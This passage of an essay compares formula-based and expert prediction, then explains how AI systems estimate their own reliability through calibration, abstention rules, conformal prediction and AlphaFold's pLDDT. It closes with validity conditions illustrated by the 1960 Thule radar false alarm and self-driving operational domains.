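Meehl believed that formulas could miss decisive facts, such as a broken leg, yet he became the best-known critic of experts who preferred their own judgement. The evidence for that criticism goes back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every one.

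Later studies had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined research on health and human behaviour and found that mechanical methods, which range from simple tallies to computer programs, were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl's earlier account of the same project covers 136 studies. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. A difference such as 60% of predictions correct against 50% counted as clear. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field or type of clinician in common, and experience made little or no difference to clinicians' accuracy.

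In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, which should have let them spot exceptions such as a broken leg. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from only a test score and their high-school record. The counsellors also had personality scores, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed cases in which clinicians could see a formula's output and override it. They concluded that the clinicians identified too many exceptions and made more mistaken corrections than good ones.

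Clinicians' overrides can make a formula's predictions less accurate even if their hunches contain real information. Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 do. Ten of the 100 who stay at home have broken legs. An observer who overrides the formula only for those ten raises the number of correct predictions to 910. Now suppose the observer also overrides it for 100 people who look tired, and 30 of them stay at home. Looking tired is a genuine sign, since these people stay at home three times as often as the group as a whole. But the observer has corrected 30 predictions and made 70 correct ones wrong, so the total drops to 870, below the formula's 900. Overrides improve accuracy only when the formula is wrong in more than half of such cases. If someone looks tired, the observer should lower their estimated chance of going from 90% to 70%, but still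 predict that they will go.

Clinicians have often objected that statistics describe groups, whereas each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or a revolver with five. He would be foolish to think that the choice doesn't matter because he will play only once. Another objection is that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit a new clinic. Grove and Meehl answer that a formula with a 20% advantage over clinicians could lose half of it and still do better, and that clinicians also learned their habits elsewhere. This second reply is weaker than the first because it assumes that the loss will be moderate, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model shows that a hospital cannot take a developer's published figures for granted.

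The studies don't settle how well clinicians recognise hard cases or rare exceptions. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could "reserve judgment" on hard cases while the formula had to predict for everyone. That was fair in a contest of accuracy, but it removed some of the evidence on whether clinicians know when not to answer, which is the ability at issue in the operational account. Rare events also have little effect on an average. In the example above, finding every broken leg adds only one percentage point, so a clinician could be very good at it and still be less accurate than the formula overall. The evidence therefore supports a narrow use of human judgement, in which people override a formula only for facts as decisive as a broken leg.

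People were also still needed to supply the facts. In 1941 the psychologist Phyllis Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. The scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatrists were correct for about 45%. Clinicians apparently noticed useful things about their patients but were bad at combining those observations.

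### Whether an ideal can settle where to use AI

Smith advised people to use a system without genuine intelligence only when they are ready to take responsibility for every piece of data and every step of inference it relies on. He was especially afraid that people would give reckoning systems work that requires judgement.

In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (2023), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk disputes that this advice follows. Pamuk accepts that Smith's standard may be a good one for intelligence but considers it highly idealised. Smith admits that people often fall short of it. If they do, showing that people are capable of judgement is not enough to justify keeping a person in charge. We would also need to know how often they exercise it well, what happens when they don't, and whether those failures are worse than the machine's. Pamuk concludes that there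 may be decisions that appear to call for judgement but are still better left to a machine.

The studies of clinicians support Pamuk's view. A parole psychiatrist presumably cared whether predictions were right and knew that prisoners were real people, but a count of 21 facts about each prisoner was much better at predicting who would fail on parole.

Pamuk also objects that Smith gives no test for telling which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning. Drawing on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, Pamuk suggests that political decisions might need judgement while purely technical ones don't. But Coeckelbergh thinks nearly all issues about AI are political. If he is right, this test would class almost every decision about AI as needing judgement. Many decisions also have both a technical and a political part. Screening patients for sepsis, for example, involves the technical task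 of estimating each patient's risk and the political one of deciding how many false alarms nurses should put up with to catch one more case.

Someone sympathetic to Smith could answer that Pamuk's comparison needs error rates, which come from past cases. When conditions change in a way that nobody has measured, there is no error rate to compare, so a supervisor who notices the change is worth having. But this gives no reason to think that only a being with Smith's kind of commitment can notice it.

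### A system that chooses its own questions

Meehl's formula failed because it had no input for the broken leg, and language models don't have that problem in the same form. They accept any text, and they have learned from a great deal of writing in which people with broken legs stay at home. A model told about the leg will lower its estimate of the chance of a cinema visit, although nobody gave it a rule about legs. But someone still has to mention the leg. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which people collected the facts, as they did for Wittman's scale. Researchers gave an OpenAI model the profiles and histories of emergency patients, and it reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

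In October 2026 Microsoft announced a study, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, in which the system also collected the information. The system, MAI-DxO, decides for itself which facts matter and when it has enough of them. It coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, an earlier Microsoft description, explains that at each step the system can ask a question, request a test or give a diagnosis, and that it checks the cost and its own reasoning before deciding whether to go on.

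EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A version that Microsoft adjusted to save money still got 81% of the difficult cases right.

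Choosing what to ask and when to stop asking is a large part of what people call clinical judgement. Microsoft's diagnostic system did both and got far more cases right, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between prediction and judgement. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, and that Microsoft's coordination added to it. A system can therefore get better at choosing questions largely because its general-purpose models have improved.

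The study compared the system with generalist physicians working alone, not with the specialists or teams who would normally handle cases this hard. The cases were simulated, so the study gives no evidence about patient outcomes. The setup also left out part of the operational account, because MAI-DxO could ask questions, order tests and diagnose, but had no option to say that a case was beyond it and refer the patient to someone else. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

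The 83% probably wouldn't trouble a defender of Smith. Mitchell counts gold medals in mathematics competitions and predictions of protein structure as achievements of reckoning, and could add diagnosis to the list. MAI-DxO worked on descriptions of patients. If someone had put another person's blood results in a file, the system would have diagnosed whoever the file described, just as Smith's computer wrote to whatever stick was in the slot. It also had nothing at stake. Mitchell thinks that today's chatbots have no self for which anything could be at stake, and that Smith's 2019 verdict that no approach to AI had begun to deal with judgement still holds.

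The physicians in the study also worked on simulated cases, so the switched blood results could have misled them too. The defender still has to say whether caring makes a practical difference. If it does, for example by leading a doctor to notice that the results can't belong to the person in the bed, researchers can test for it by giving people and machines cases with switched results, and a machine might pass. If caring makes no difference to what anyone does, it could still matter for whether a machine is intelligent or responsible, but it would be irrelevant to whether someone should rely on the machine's diagnosis. Mitchell seems to take the first option, arguing that AI cannot yet deal reliably with whatever lies outside its training, a claim that better performance could refute.

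### What better prediction could supply

On a modest reading, a machine could meet Kant's requirement by predicting better. The regress shows that applying a rule cannot always mean consulting another rule. This is a serious problem for a system that has only a rulebook, but a trained network doesn't look up a rule to recognise a tumour in an image. It learned to do so from examples, which is also how Kant thought people improve their judgement. If judgement is the ability to sort cases correctly without further instructions, a network that sorts more cases correctly has better judgement. A stricter Kantian would say that a judge must also understand the answer as something that can be right or wrong, and no level of accuracy guarantees that understanding.

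Smith's account leaves the least room for better prediction to produce judgement, because Smith classes predictive success without commitment as reckoning, however impressive that success is. A current language model can still meet part of the account. If told about the swapped USB stick, it can explain that the file is now on the wrong one, and so put into words a distinction that the computer in the example could not draw, but improving its predictions would not make it care where the file went.

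Better prediction isn't enough on the economists' account either, because someone could know exactly how likely each outcome is and still not know what the outcomes are worth. A machine can predict what people would say each outcome is worth, and when their preferences are settled, that may be enough to make the decision. If people haven't yet made up their minds, as in a hospital that has never discussed how many false alarms to accept, the machine has no settled answer to predict.

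The operational account is the one a machine could satisfy by prediction, provided it predicts the right thing. To handle the broken leg, Meehl's formula needed to predict whether its own forecast would hold and whether asking a question, such as whether anything had changed since last week, would alter it. Better forecasts of cinema visits would not have helped. As systems A and B showed, we cannot infer from a system's accuracy how well it makes these predictions about its own output, so we need to measure how well current models estimate their own chance of being right. People still have to supply the costs *L* and *D*, since a system cannot work out from a 10% chance of error alone whether that chance is too high.

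## Confidence scores, abstention and coverage guarantees

A system that chooses between answering and handing a case over needs an estimate of its own chance of being right. Most networks that sort inputs into classes already output something that looks like one. For each possible answer *i*, the network computes a number *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

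$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network gives the answer with the largest *p*, and people often read that *p* as the network's confidence. Suppose the logits for three possible diagnoses are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the raw confidence in the first diagnosis is 54.6/64.7, or 84%.

Such diagnoses may well be right less than 84% of the time. The likely reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that training penalises a network for putting low probability on the correct answer. Once the network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can reduce the penalty further mainly by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. In one of their training runs, the last stretch lowered the error rate on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

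### Correcting the raw score

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before applying the softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits in the example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in the first diagnosis falls from 84% to 63%. A *T* below 1 would raise it. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so the network gives the same answers and its accuracy does not change.

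To find *T*, developers try different values on held-out cases whose correct answers are known from an outside source. For each value, they average the penalty −log *p* over the cases, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct answer, and they keep the *T* with the lowest average. The penalty is 0.17 when *p* is 84% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%, so a few confident mistakes are enough to raise *T*.

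Guo and colleagues tried this on a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes, and its expected calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of one, raised the error to 25.5% because it fitted the quirks of the held-out images. Overconfidence in these networks was apparently much the same across images and classes, so adjusting one number could correct most of it.

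Temperature scaling improves calibration but does little for discrimination. With two possible answers it cannot change how cases rank by confidence, and with more answers it changes the ranking only incidentally. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a real score much like that of system A, which gave every answer 60%. They had a small language model answer questions, mostly about a passage of text, and state its certainty each time. The expected calibration error was 0.07, but the stated certainty took eight values across 10,705 answers and separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

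Alves and Vermeersch then graded many of the model's answers and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the numbers in the model's last layer. The classifier's calibration error was worse, at 0.22, but its AUROC was about 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would let through roughly 65% of the answers, and 95% of those would be right, compared with about 81% of all answers. The same cut-off applied to the model's stated confidence let through almost everything. The classifier's advantage may not carry over to other kinds of question, because about 98% of the answers came from one dataset, and on 164 questions from a second one its AUROC was only 0.62. Still, the experiment shows that a model's internal state can contain information about its errors that is missing from its stated confidence.

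### When to stay silent

If confidence is calibrated, the rule for abstention follows from what each outcome is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that someone sets higher the worse errors are. A system with confidence *c* that answers will earn on average

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

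The expected score from answering is zero or more exactly when the system's confidence *c* is at least *t*, so the system should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. If wrong answers lose no points, as in many tests of language models, *t* is 0 and the system should always guess.

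The rule is the earlier one with costs *L* and *D* in another form, since *t* = 1 − *D*/*L*.

The derivation treats *c* as the true chance of being right. Suppose an overconfident system is right on only 60% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. With *t* = 0.75, it will give all of those answers and score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on each, whereas abstaining would score 0.

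Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, trace this approach to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out the best strategy for a classifier that incurs a fixed penalty whenever it abstains. Chow's solution assumes that the true probabilities are available, but developers have only estimates of them, and often nobody can quantify how bad an error would be.

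Someone who cannot quantify the harm of an error can still choose a trade-off between the share of cases the system answers, called its coverage, and the error rate among those answers, called its selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve. System B gave its six right answers higher confidence than its four wrong ones. If it answers only the six questions with the highest confidence, its coverage is 60% and its risk is zero. At 80% coverage, two of its eight answers are wrong, a risk of 25%, and at full coverage the risk is 40%. System A's confidence gives no reason to drop one question before another, so its expected risk is 40% at any coverage and its curve is flat.

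A developer can then either cap the risk and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. To answer 80% of cases, the developer sets the confidence threshold so that 20% of held-out cases fall below it. If the cases in deployment are harder than the held-out ones, the system may answer fewer than 80% of them, make more errors than the curve shows, or both.

### Conformal prediction

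Instead of attaching a probability to a single answer, conformal prediction produces a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any trained predictor. Suppose a network assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses, and a hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
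2. Give each case a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network put on the confirmed diagnosis.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Call it *q*.
4. For a new patient, compute the misfit score of every possible diagnosis and put those with a score of at most *q* in the set.

If *q* is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives a patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for bronchitis and 10% for asthma, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. For a patient with 95% for pneumonia, it contains only pneumonia. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, so the hospital could have the system act only when the set contains a single diagnosis. Alves and Vermeersch mention agents that similarly ask for help when more than one action remains plausible.

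The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 99 calibration cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a misfit score, although nobody knows it yet. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, this score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is at most *q* exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, *q* is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

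This argument does not require the network to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor network produces high misfit scores, which raise *q* and make the sets larger, but the sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time. Few other machine learning methods offer a guarantee under such weak assumptions about the model. Alves and Vermeersch note that researchers have extended the idea to abstention, choosing the threshold so that the error rate among the answers a language model gives stays below a target.

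However, the 90% is partly an average over the calibration cases the hospital might have collected. For any particular set of 99 cases, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, which falls to about 0.3 points with 9,999 cases.

More importantly, it is an average over patients. Suppose 90% of patients are adults, whose sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and 10% are children, whose sets contain it only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is

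$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.855+0.045=0.90$$

The guarantee holds, but among 1,000 patients the sets miss the right diagnosis for 45 of the 900 adults and 55 of the 100 children. A doctor who sees only children and relies on the 90% would be badly misled. (In this field, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, rather than the share of cases a system answers.)

The hospital can fix this particular problem by calibrating separately on children, which gives them their own *q* and a 90% guarantee. It needs enough confirmed cases from children to do this, and it faces the reference-class problem again because someone has to suspect that children differ from other patients.

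Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual input, so that a patient with particular symptoms and test results had a 90% chance of getting a set with the right diagnosis. Statisticians including Vladimir Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman have proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration cases will almost certainly include none exactly like the new one, so they place no limit on what the right answer might be for that exact input. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for that input without further assumptions must therefore include any given answer, however absurd, at least 90% of the time. If the answer is a number, such as a blood pressure, the sets must have infinite average length. Developers can get approximate guarantees by assuming, for example, that similar patients tend to have similar diagnoses,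 but then the guarantees depend on that assumption too.

Exchangeability can also fail. If the hospital opens a children's ward and half its patients are children, coverage drops to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70%. The procedure still uses the same *q*, so each patient gets the same set as before. Rudner and Toner's (2024) CSET brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety* warns that such violations are often impossible to detect, and that the standard assumptions would fail in all its examples of applications where machine learning is prone to go wrong. This seems right about the examples, but many uses are more stable, and a hospital that regularly confirms diagnoses can keep recalibrating.

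### AlphaFold's confidence score

When DeepMind applied its protein model AlphaFold 2 to nearly every human protein, it also published a confidence score, called pLDDT, for each part of each predicted structure. DeepMind (2021) described the aim as a question: "Can the model identify the parts of its prediction likely to be reliable?" Thousands of experimental structures have since become available for comparison, which makes pLDDT one of the best-studied examples of machine self-assessment.

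A protein is a chain of units called residues, and AlphaFold predicts where the atoms of each residue lie. A residue's pLDDT is its predicted score on the local distance difference test (lDDT), which compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. As *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains, the test uses pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of each other in the experimental structure. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The test finds the share of the distances between paired atoms that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If a residue has 20 such distances and the prediction reproduces 10, 14, 18 and 20 of them at the four tolerances, the score is the average of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, or 77.5 out of 100.

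During training, the developers knew the experimental structures, so they could compute the true lDDT of every residue AlphaFold predicted. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a small additional network that learned to predict which range the true score would fall in, using the numbers AlphaFold had computed for that residue by the end of its calculation. A new protein has no experimental structure for comparison, so the small network's estimate is used as the pLDDT. Developers can also add such a network after training the main model. For *SimpleFold* (2025), a later protein model, its developers trained the main model, froze it, and then trained a confidence network with the scale divided into 50 ranges.

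On average, the estimates are very close to the true scores. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) compared pLDDT with the true score on about 2.76 million residues from structures newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9, so residues with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 89 on average, and those with 50 had about 50. The correlation was 0.73, so individual residues often differed considerably from the line.

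AlphaFold's developers themselves used the confidence score to choose training data. Jumper and colleagues had an early version of the model predict about 350,000 structures that no one had determined by experiment, so they could not check the predictions against known answers. They kept those with high confidence and trained a new model on them together with real structures. The new model was considerably more accurate.

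*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on high-confidence errors. The researchers laid AlphaFold's predictions over recent crystal structures and measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its experimental position.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
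| above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The error rises steadily as confidence falls, so the score helps distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But even above 90, which DeepMind labels very high confidence, one atom in ten was off by more than 2 Å. Because so many residues were in that band, it contained about two thirds of all errors that large. Rejecting every residue at 90 or below would have lowered the rate of such errors only from about 13% to 10%. For human proteins, the same rule would keep only 36% of residues.

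Proteins are flexible, so AlphaFold's errors don't account for all of the disagreement. When researchers crystallise the same protein in two different ways, the positions of 5% of these atoms differ by more than 2 Å. Very confident predictions therefore seem to differ from experiment about twice as often as two experiments differ from each other. The gap is larger for side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone and often determine what binds to it. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed from the experimental model and 7% were clearly incompatible with the data, compared with 6% and 2% for pairs of crystals.

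Part of the remaining gap comes from what the score measures. The lDDT assesses distances between nearby atoms, so two halves of a protein can both score highly even if the prediction puts them at the wrong angle to each other. Terwilliger and colleagues found many such distortions. In these cases the pLDDT may be accurate, and the user errs by treating it as confidence in the whole structure. AlphaFold provides separate scores for how the parts fit together.

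More recent work has found errors that this does not explain. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) searched AlphaFold's public database for physically implausible structures and found many helices 100 to 300 residues long, some with sharp bends, often with a pLDDT above 70. It also cites experiments in which changing five residues, too few to matter biologically, drastically changed the predicted structure but left the confidence similar. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) studied models in the style of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. For pairs of proteins held together by a small "molecular glue", the rank correlation between pLDDT and the size of the error was only 0.42. A new score that also used the changes in the model's internal numbers as it built the structure reached 0.73. As with the language model, the network contained some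 information about its errors that the usual confidence score missed.

pLDDT can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes "near-predictive" regions, which are mostly correct despite their low scores. More often, a low score is a useful warning. Many low-scoring stretches of human proteins probably have no fixed shape, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that pLDDT identifies such stretches about as well as the best specialised software.

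A confidence score can also remain informative on unfamiliar cases. *Orb-v3* (2025) describes a model that predicts the forces on atoms and copies AlphaFold's approach to estimating confidence. The model's confidence still tracked its error on datasets unlike the training data, which could be checked because the correct forces for those datasets were known.

A high confidence score can be accurate and still mislead, as AlphaFold's predictions for fluorescent proteins show. These proteins glow because a few of their own residues fuse into a ring-shaped structure called a chromophore. *Barrel Shape and Chromophore Rigidity Predict Fluorescent-Protein Photophysics* reports that AlphaFold's predictions for 51 of them have an average confidence score (pLDDT) of 96.7, but none contains the finished chromophore. The score estimates how well the predicted atoms match a crystal structure. They may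 match very well, but the score doesn't measure whether the prediction includes the chromophore, so a biologist has to know to check for it.

Crystallographers can rely on pLDDT more safely than drug designers who work from the prediction alone, because a confident region that is wrong will fit the crystallographers' X-ray data poorly. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that the main crystallography programs now convert the score into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position, for use in working out a new structure from X-ray data.

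Rudner and Toner give a simpler example of what a score can miss. A network that reads handwritten postcodes has ten possible outputs, the digits 0 to 9, and its probabilities must add up to 1. If it is given an image of a bug squashed on the envelope, it still divides all its confidence among the ten digits. Temperature scaling may spread that confidence more evenly, and conformal prediction will give a set of digits, but neither has an output for "this is not a digit". The confidence might be low enough for the system to abstain, but nothing ensures this. The developers had already fixed *T*, the threshold and *q* using cases with known answers, assuming that later cases would be like them. The score indicates how reliable the system is if that assumption holds, but computing it does not test the assumption.

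## Conditions under which a prediction holds

A system that reads postcodes gives informative confidence scores only if the image shows a digit. Every learned system has validity conditions like this, which are facts about its situation that must hold for its outputs to be informative. These conditions fall into four types, and the table gives an example of each from an imaginary model that uses hospital records to predict which patients will develop sepsis.

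| Condition | How it could fail | Would the records look unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs resemble the training cases | A hospital uses a model trained on adults for children | Yes |
| The measurements mean what they meant in training | The laboratory changes its test kit, and the same blood now gives a higher reading | Perhaps not one by one, though the average would move |
| The causal relations persist | Doctors start giving antibiotics earlier, so fewer patients with the same symptoms develop sepsis | Not necessarily |
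| The question is still the one the user cares about | The model predicts which patients the hospital will bill for sepsis, but a nurse wants to know who needs treatment now | No |

A model that receives only the records has a fair chance of detecting a child among adults, but much less chance of detecting that doctors have changed their habits or that its designers trained it to answer a slightly different question. Designers can try to list such conditions in advance or to train the system to recognise when something is wrong.

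### The moon over Thule

On October 5, 1960, the rising moon set off the highest level of alarm at the US air-defence headquarters in Colorado, according to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the warning system by the Air Force's Air Defense Command. The US military had just begun using a giant radar at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty.

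A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. Engineers had designed this radar to detect missiles up to 4,800 km away, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent more pulses, and it could not match an echo to its pulse. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's reflections looked on the screens exactly as those of much nearer missiles might have.

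Accounts of what stopped the alarm differ. In the Air Defense Command's history, staff in Colorado treated it as false because the system never predicted where any missiles would land. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, give the date as September 6 and credit an Air Force captain at Thule who suspected a malfunction. The captain turned off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and inferred that they were reflections from the moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, adds that international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

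Engineers later made the radar change its frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo still returned on the frequency in use, but the moon's returned after the frequency had changed. As with the moon, engineers learned of other conditions from the false alarms that occurred when those conditions failed. Maintenance equipment and vehicles near the antennas caused electrical interference, and then satellites and their debris set off alarms until a modification in July 1961.

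### Smith's argument about proofs and models

Smith told the story of Thule to a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. The US Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct. Smith said that such a proof could not have prevented the alarm.

To prove a program correct, programmers need a specification that describes the result the program should produce. The proof shows that any machine that follows the program's steps will produce a result that fits the specification. Suppose the specification requires two numbers whose product is 14. A program that always answers 1 and 14 provably meets it, even if the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, a program can still meet the specification by answering −1 and −14.

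A careful programmer would eventually repair that specification, but Smith argues more fundamentally that the program and the specification both describe the world in terms of the same model. Every model must leave things out to be usable. A model for a machine that administers drugs might include the patient's weight but not the patient's taste in music. The machine, however, injects the drug into an actual patient, with all the characteristics the model omits. A proof checks the program against the specification but doesn't check the model against the world. At Thule, the program could have matched its specification perfectly even if neither accounted for the moon. Smith therefore wanted to call the result of such a proof "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

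Simulations have the same gap, because programmers build them from the model too. Smith had more confidence in long trials under real conditions. Human reasoning also uses partial models, so Smith was as worried about a person deciding in seconds to launch missiles as about a computer doing so.

A learned system usually has no full specification, so it is tested against held-out cases instead. These cases are better than a specification in one respect, because they come from the real world. But someone chose which measurements to record and which answers count as correct, and the test does not check those choices.

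The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought that Smith had claimed too much, and in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) he points out that people use "model" for two different things. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft in only some ways. When we count five oranges in a bowl, we also leave things out, such as their colour, but the count is exactly true, so leaving things out is not in itself an error. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers can have a specification that is exactly right, because its subject is mathematics.

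Ladkin also borrows an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley used against John Locke. If we had access to the world only through approximate models, we could never compare a model with the world to see whether it was any good. Since we do make such comparisons, we must have some other access to the world, and we may sometimes be able to put what we learn that way directly into a specification.

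These objections count against Smith's universal claim but not against the Thule case. As Ladkin accepts, it may be impossible to establish precisely that a missile-warning system or a drug dispenser does what its users intend. Most predictions that people want from learned systems, about patients, roads or missiles, are closer to these cases than to computing a greatest common divisor.

Ladkin shows how to state a guarantee for a system that can fail from outside causes. Designers can prove that the program behaves as required unless the hardware has failed. For a system with a human operator, they can prove that it behaves as required if the operator follows the rules. Developers could state the reliability of a learned system in the same form, for example that it is right 99% of the time if certain conditions hold. Anyone who relies on that statement needs a list of the conditions.

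### Whether anyone can list the conditions

Smith doubted that anyone could list every requirement and condition of use, even for a refrigerator. A buyer might specify an internal temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a power consumption below 200 watts and half a cubic metre of space. The buyer would also want a refrigerator that does not fling projectiles across the kitchen when opened, but would never think to write this down. The conditions of use are just as open-ended. A working refrigerator will miss its temperature range if the owner runs a toaster inside it, spins it at 10,000 revolutions per minute or unplugs it.

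John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars, the oars must be unbroken, and they must fit the rowlocks. Someone can always think of another requirement, so a program that had to confirm them all before acting would never act.

McCarthy's solution was to have the program assume that nothing is wrong unless its facts imply otherwise. In a simplified form, the rule for boats becomes

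$$\text{boat}(x)\wedge\neg\,\text{abnormal}(x)\rightarrow\text{crosses}(x)$$

which reads "if *x* is a boat and is not abnormal, *x* gets across". The program then treats as few boats as abnormal as its facts allow. If it learns that this boat leaks, and it has a rule that leaking boats are abnormal, it withdraws its conclusion. This makes the rule usable without a complete list, but it does nothing to reveal what the list lacks. A program that reasoned this way at Thule would have found nothing abnormal, because none of its facts connected the moon with the radar.

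Smith remarked in 1985 that computer programs had no common sense. Current language models have learned a good deal of it from text, and one given a description of the radar and the sky might well suggest that the radar had detected the moon. This knowledge helps with conditions people have written about, provided that the model receives the description.

Engineers of self-driving cars use a list of conditions called an operational design domain. California's regulations, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) quotes them, define it as the domain "in which an automated function or system is designed to properly operate", including the area, types of road, speeds and weather. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to identify this domain before it can offer driverless rides to the public.

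Waymo's declared domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes all rain and fog but excludes widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its designers intend it to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over somewhere safe. This is a sensible answer to the qualification problem for something like snow, because the company can test the cars inside the domain, a regulator can read the list of conditions, and the cars stay off the road when widespread snow or ice is forecast.

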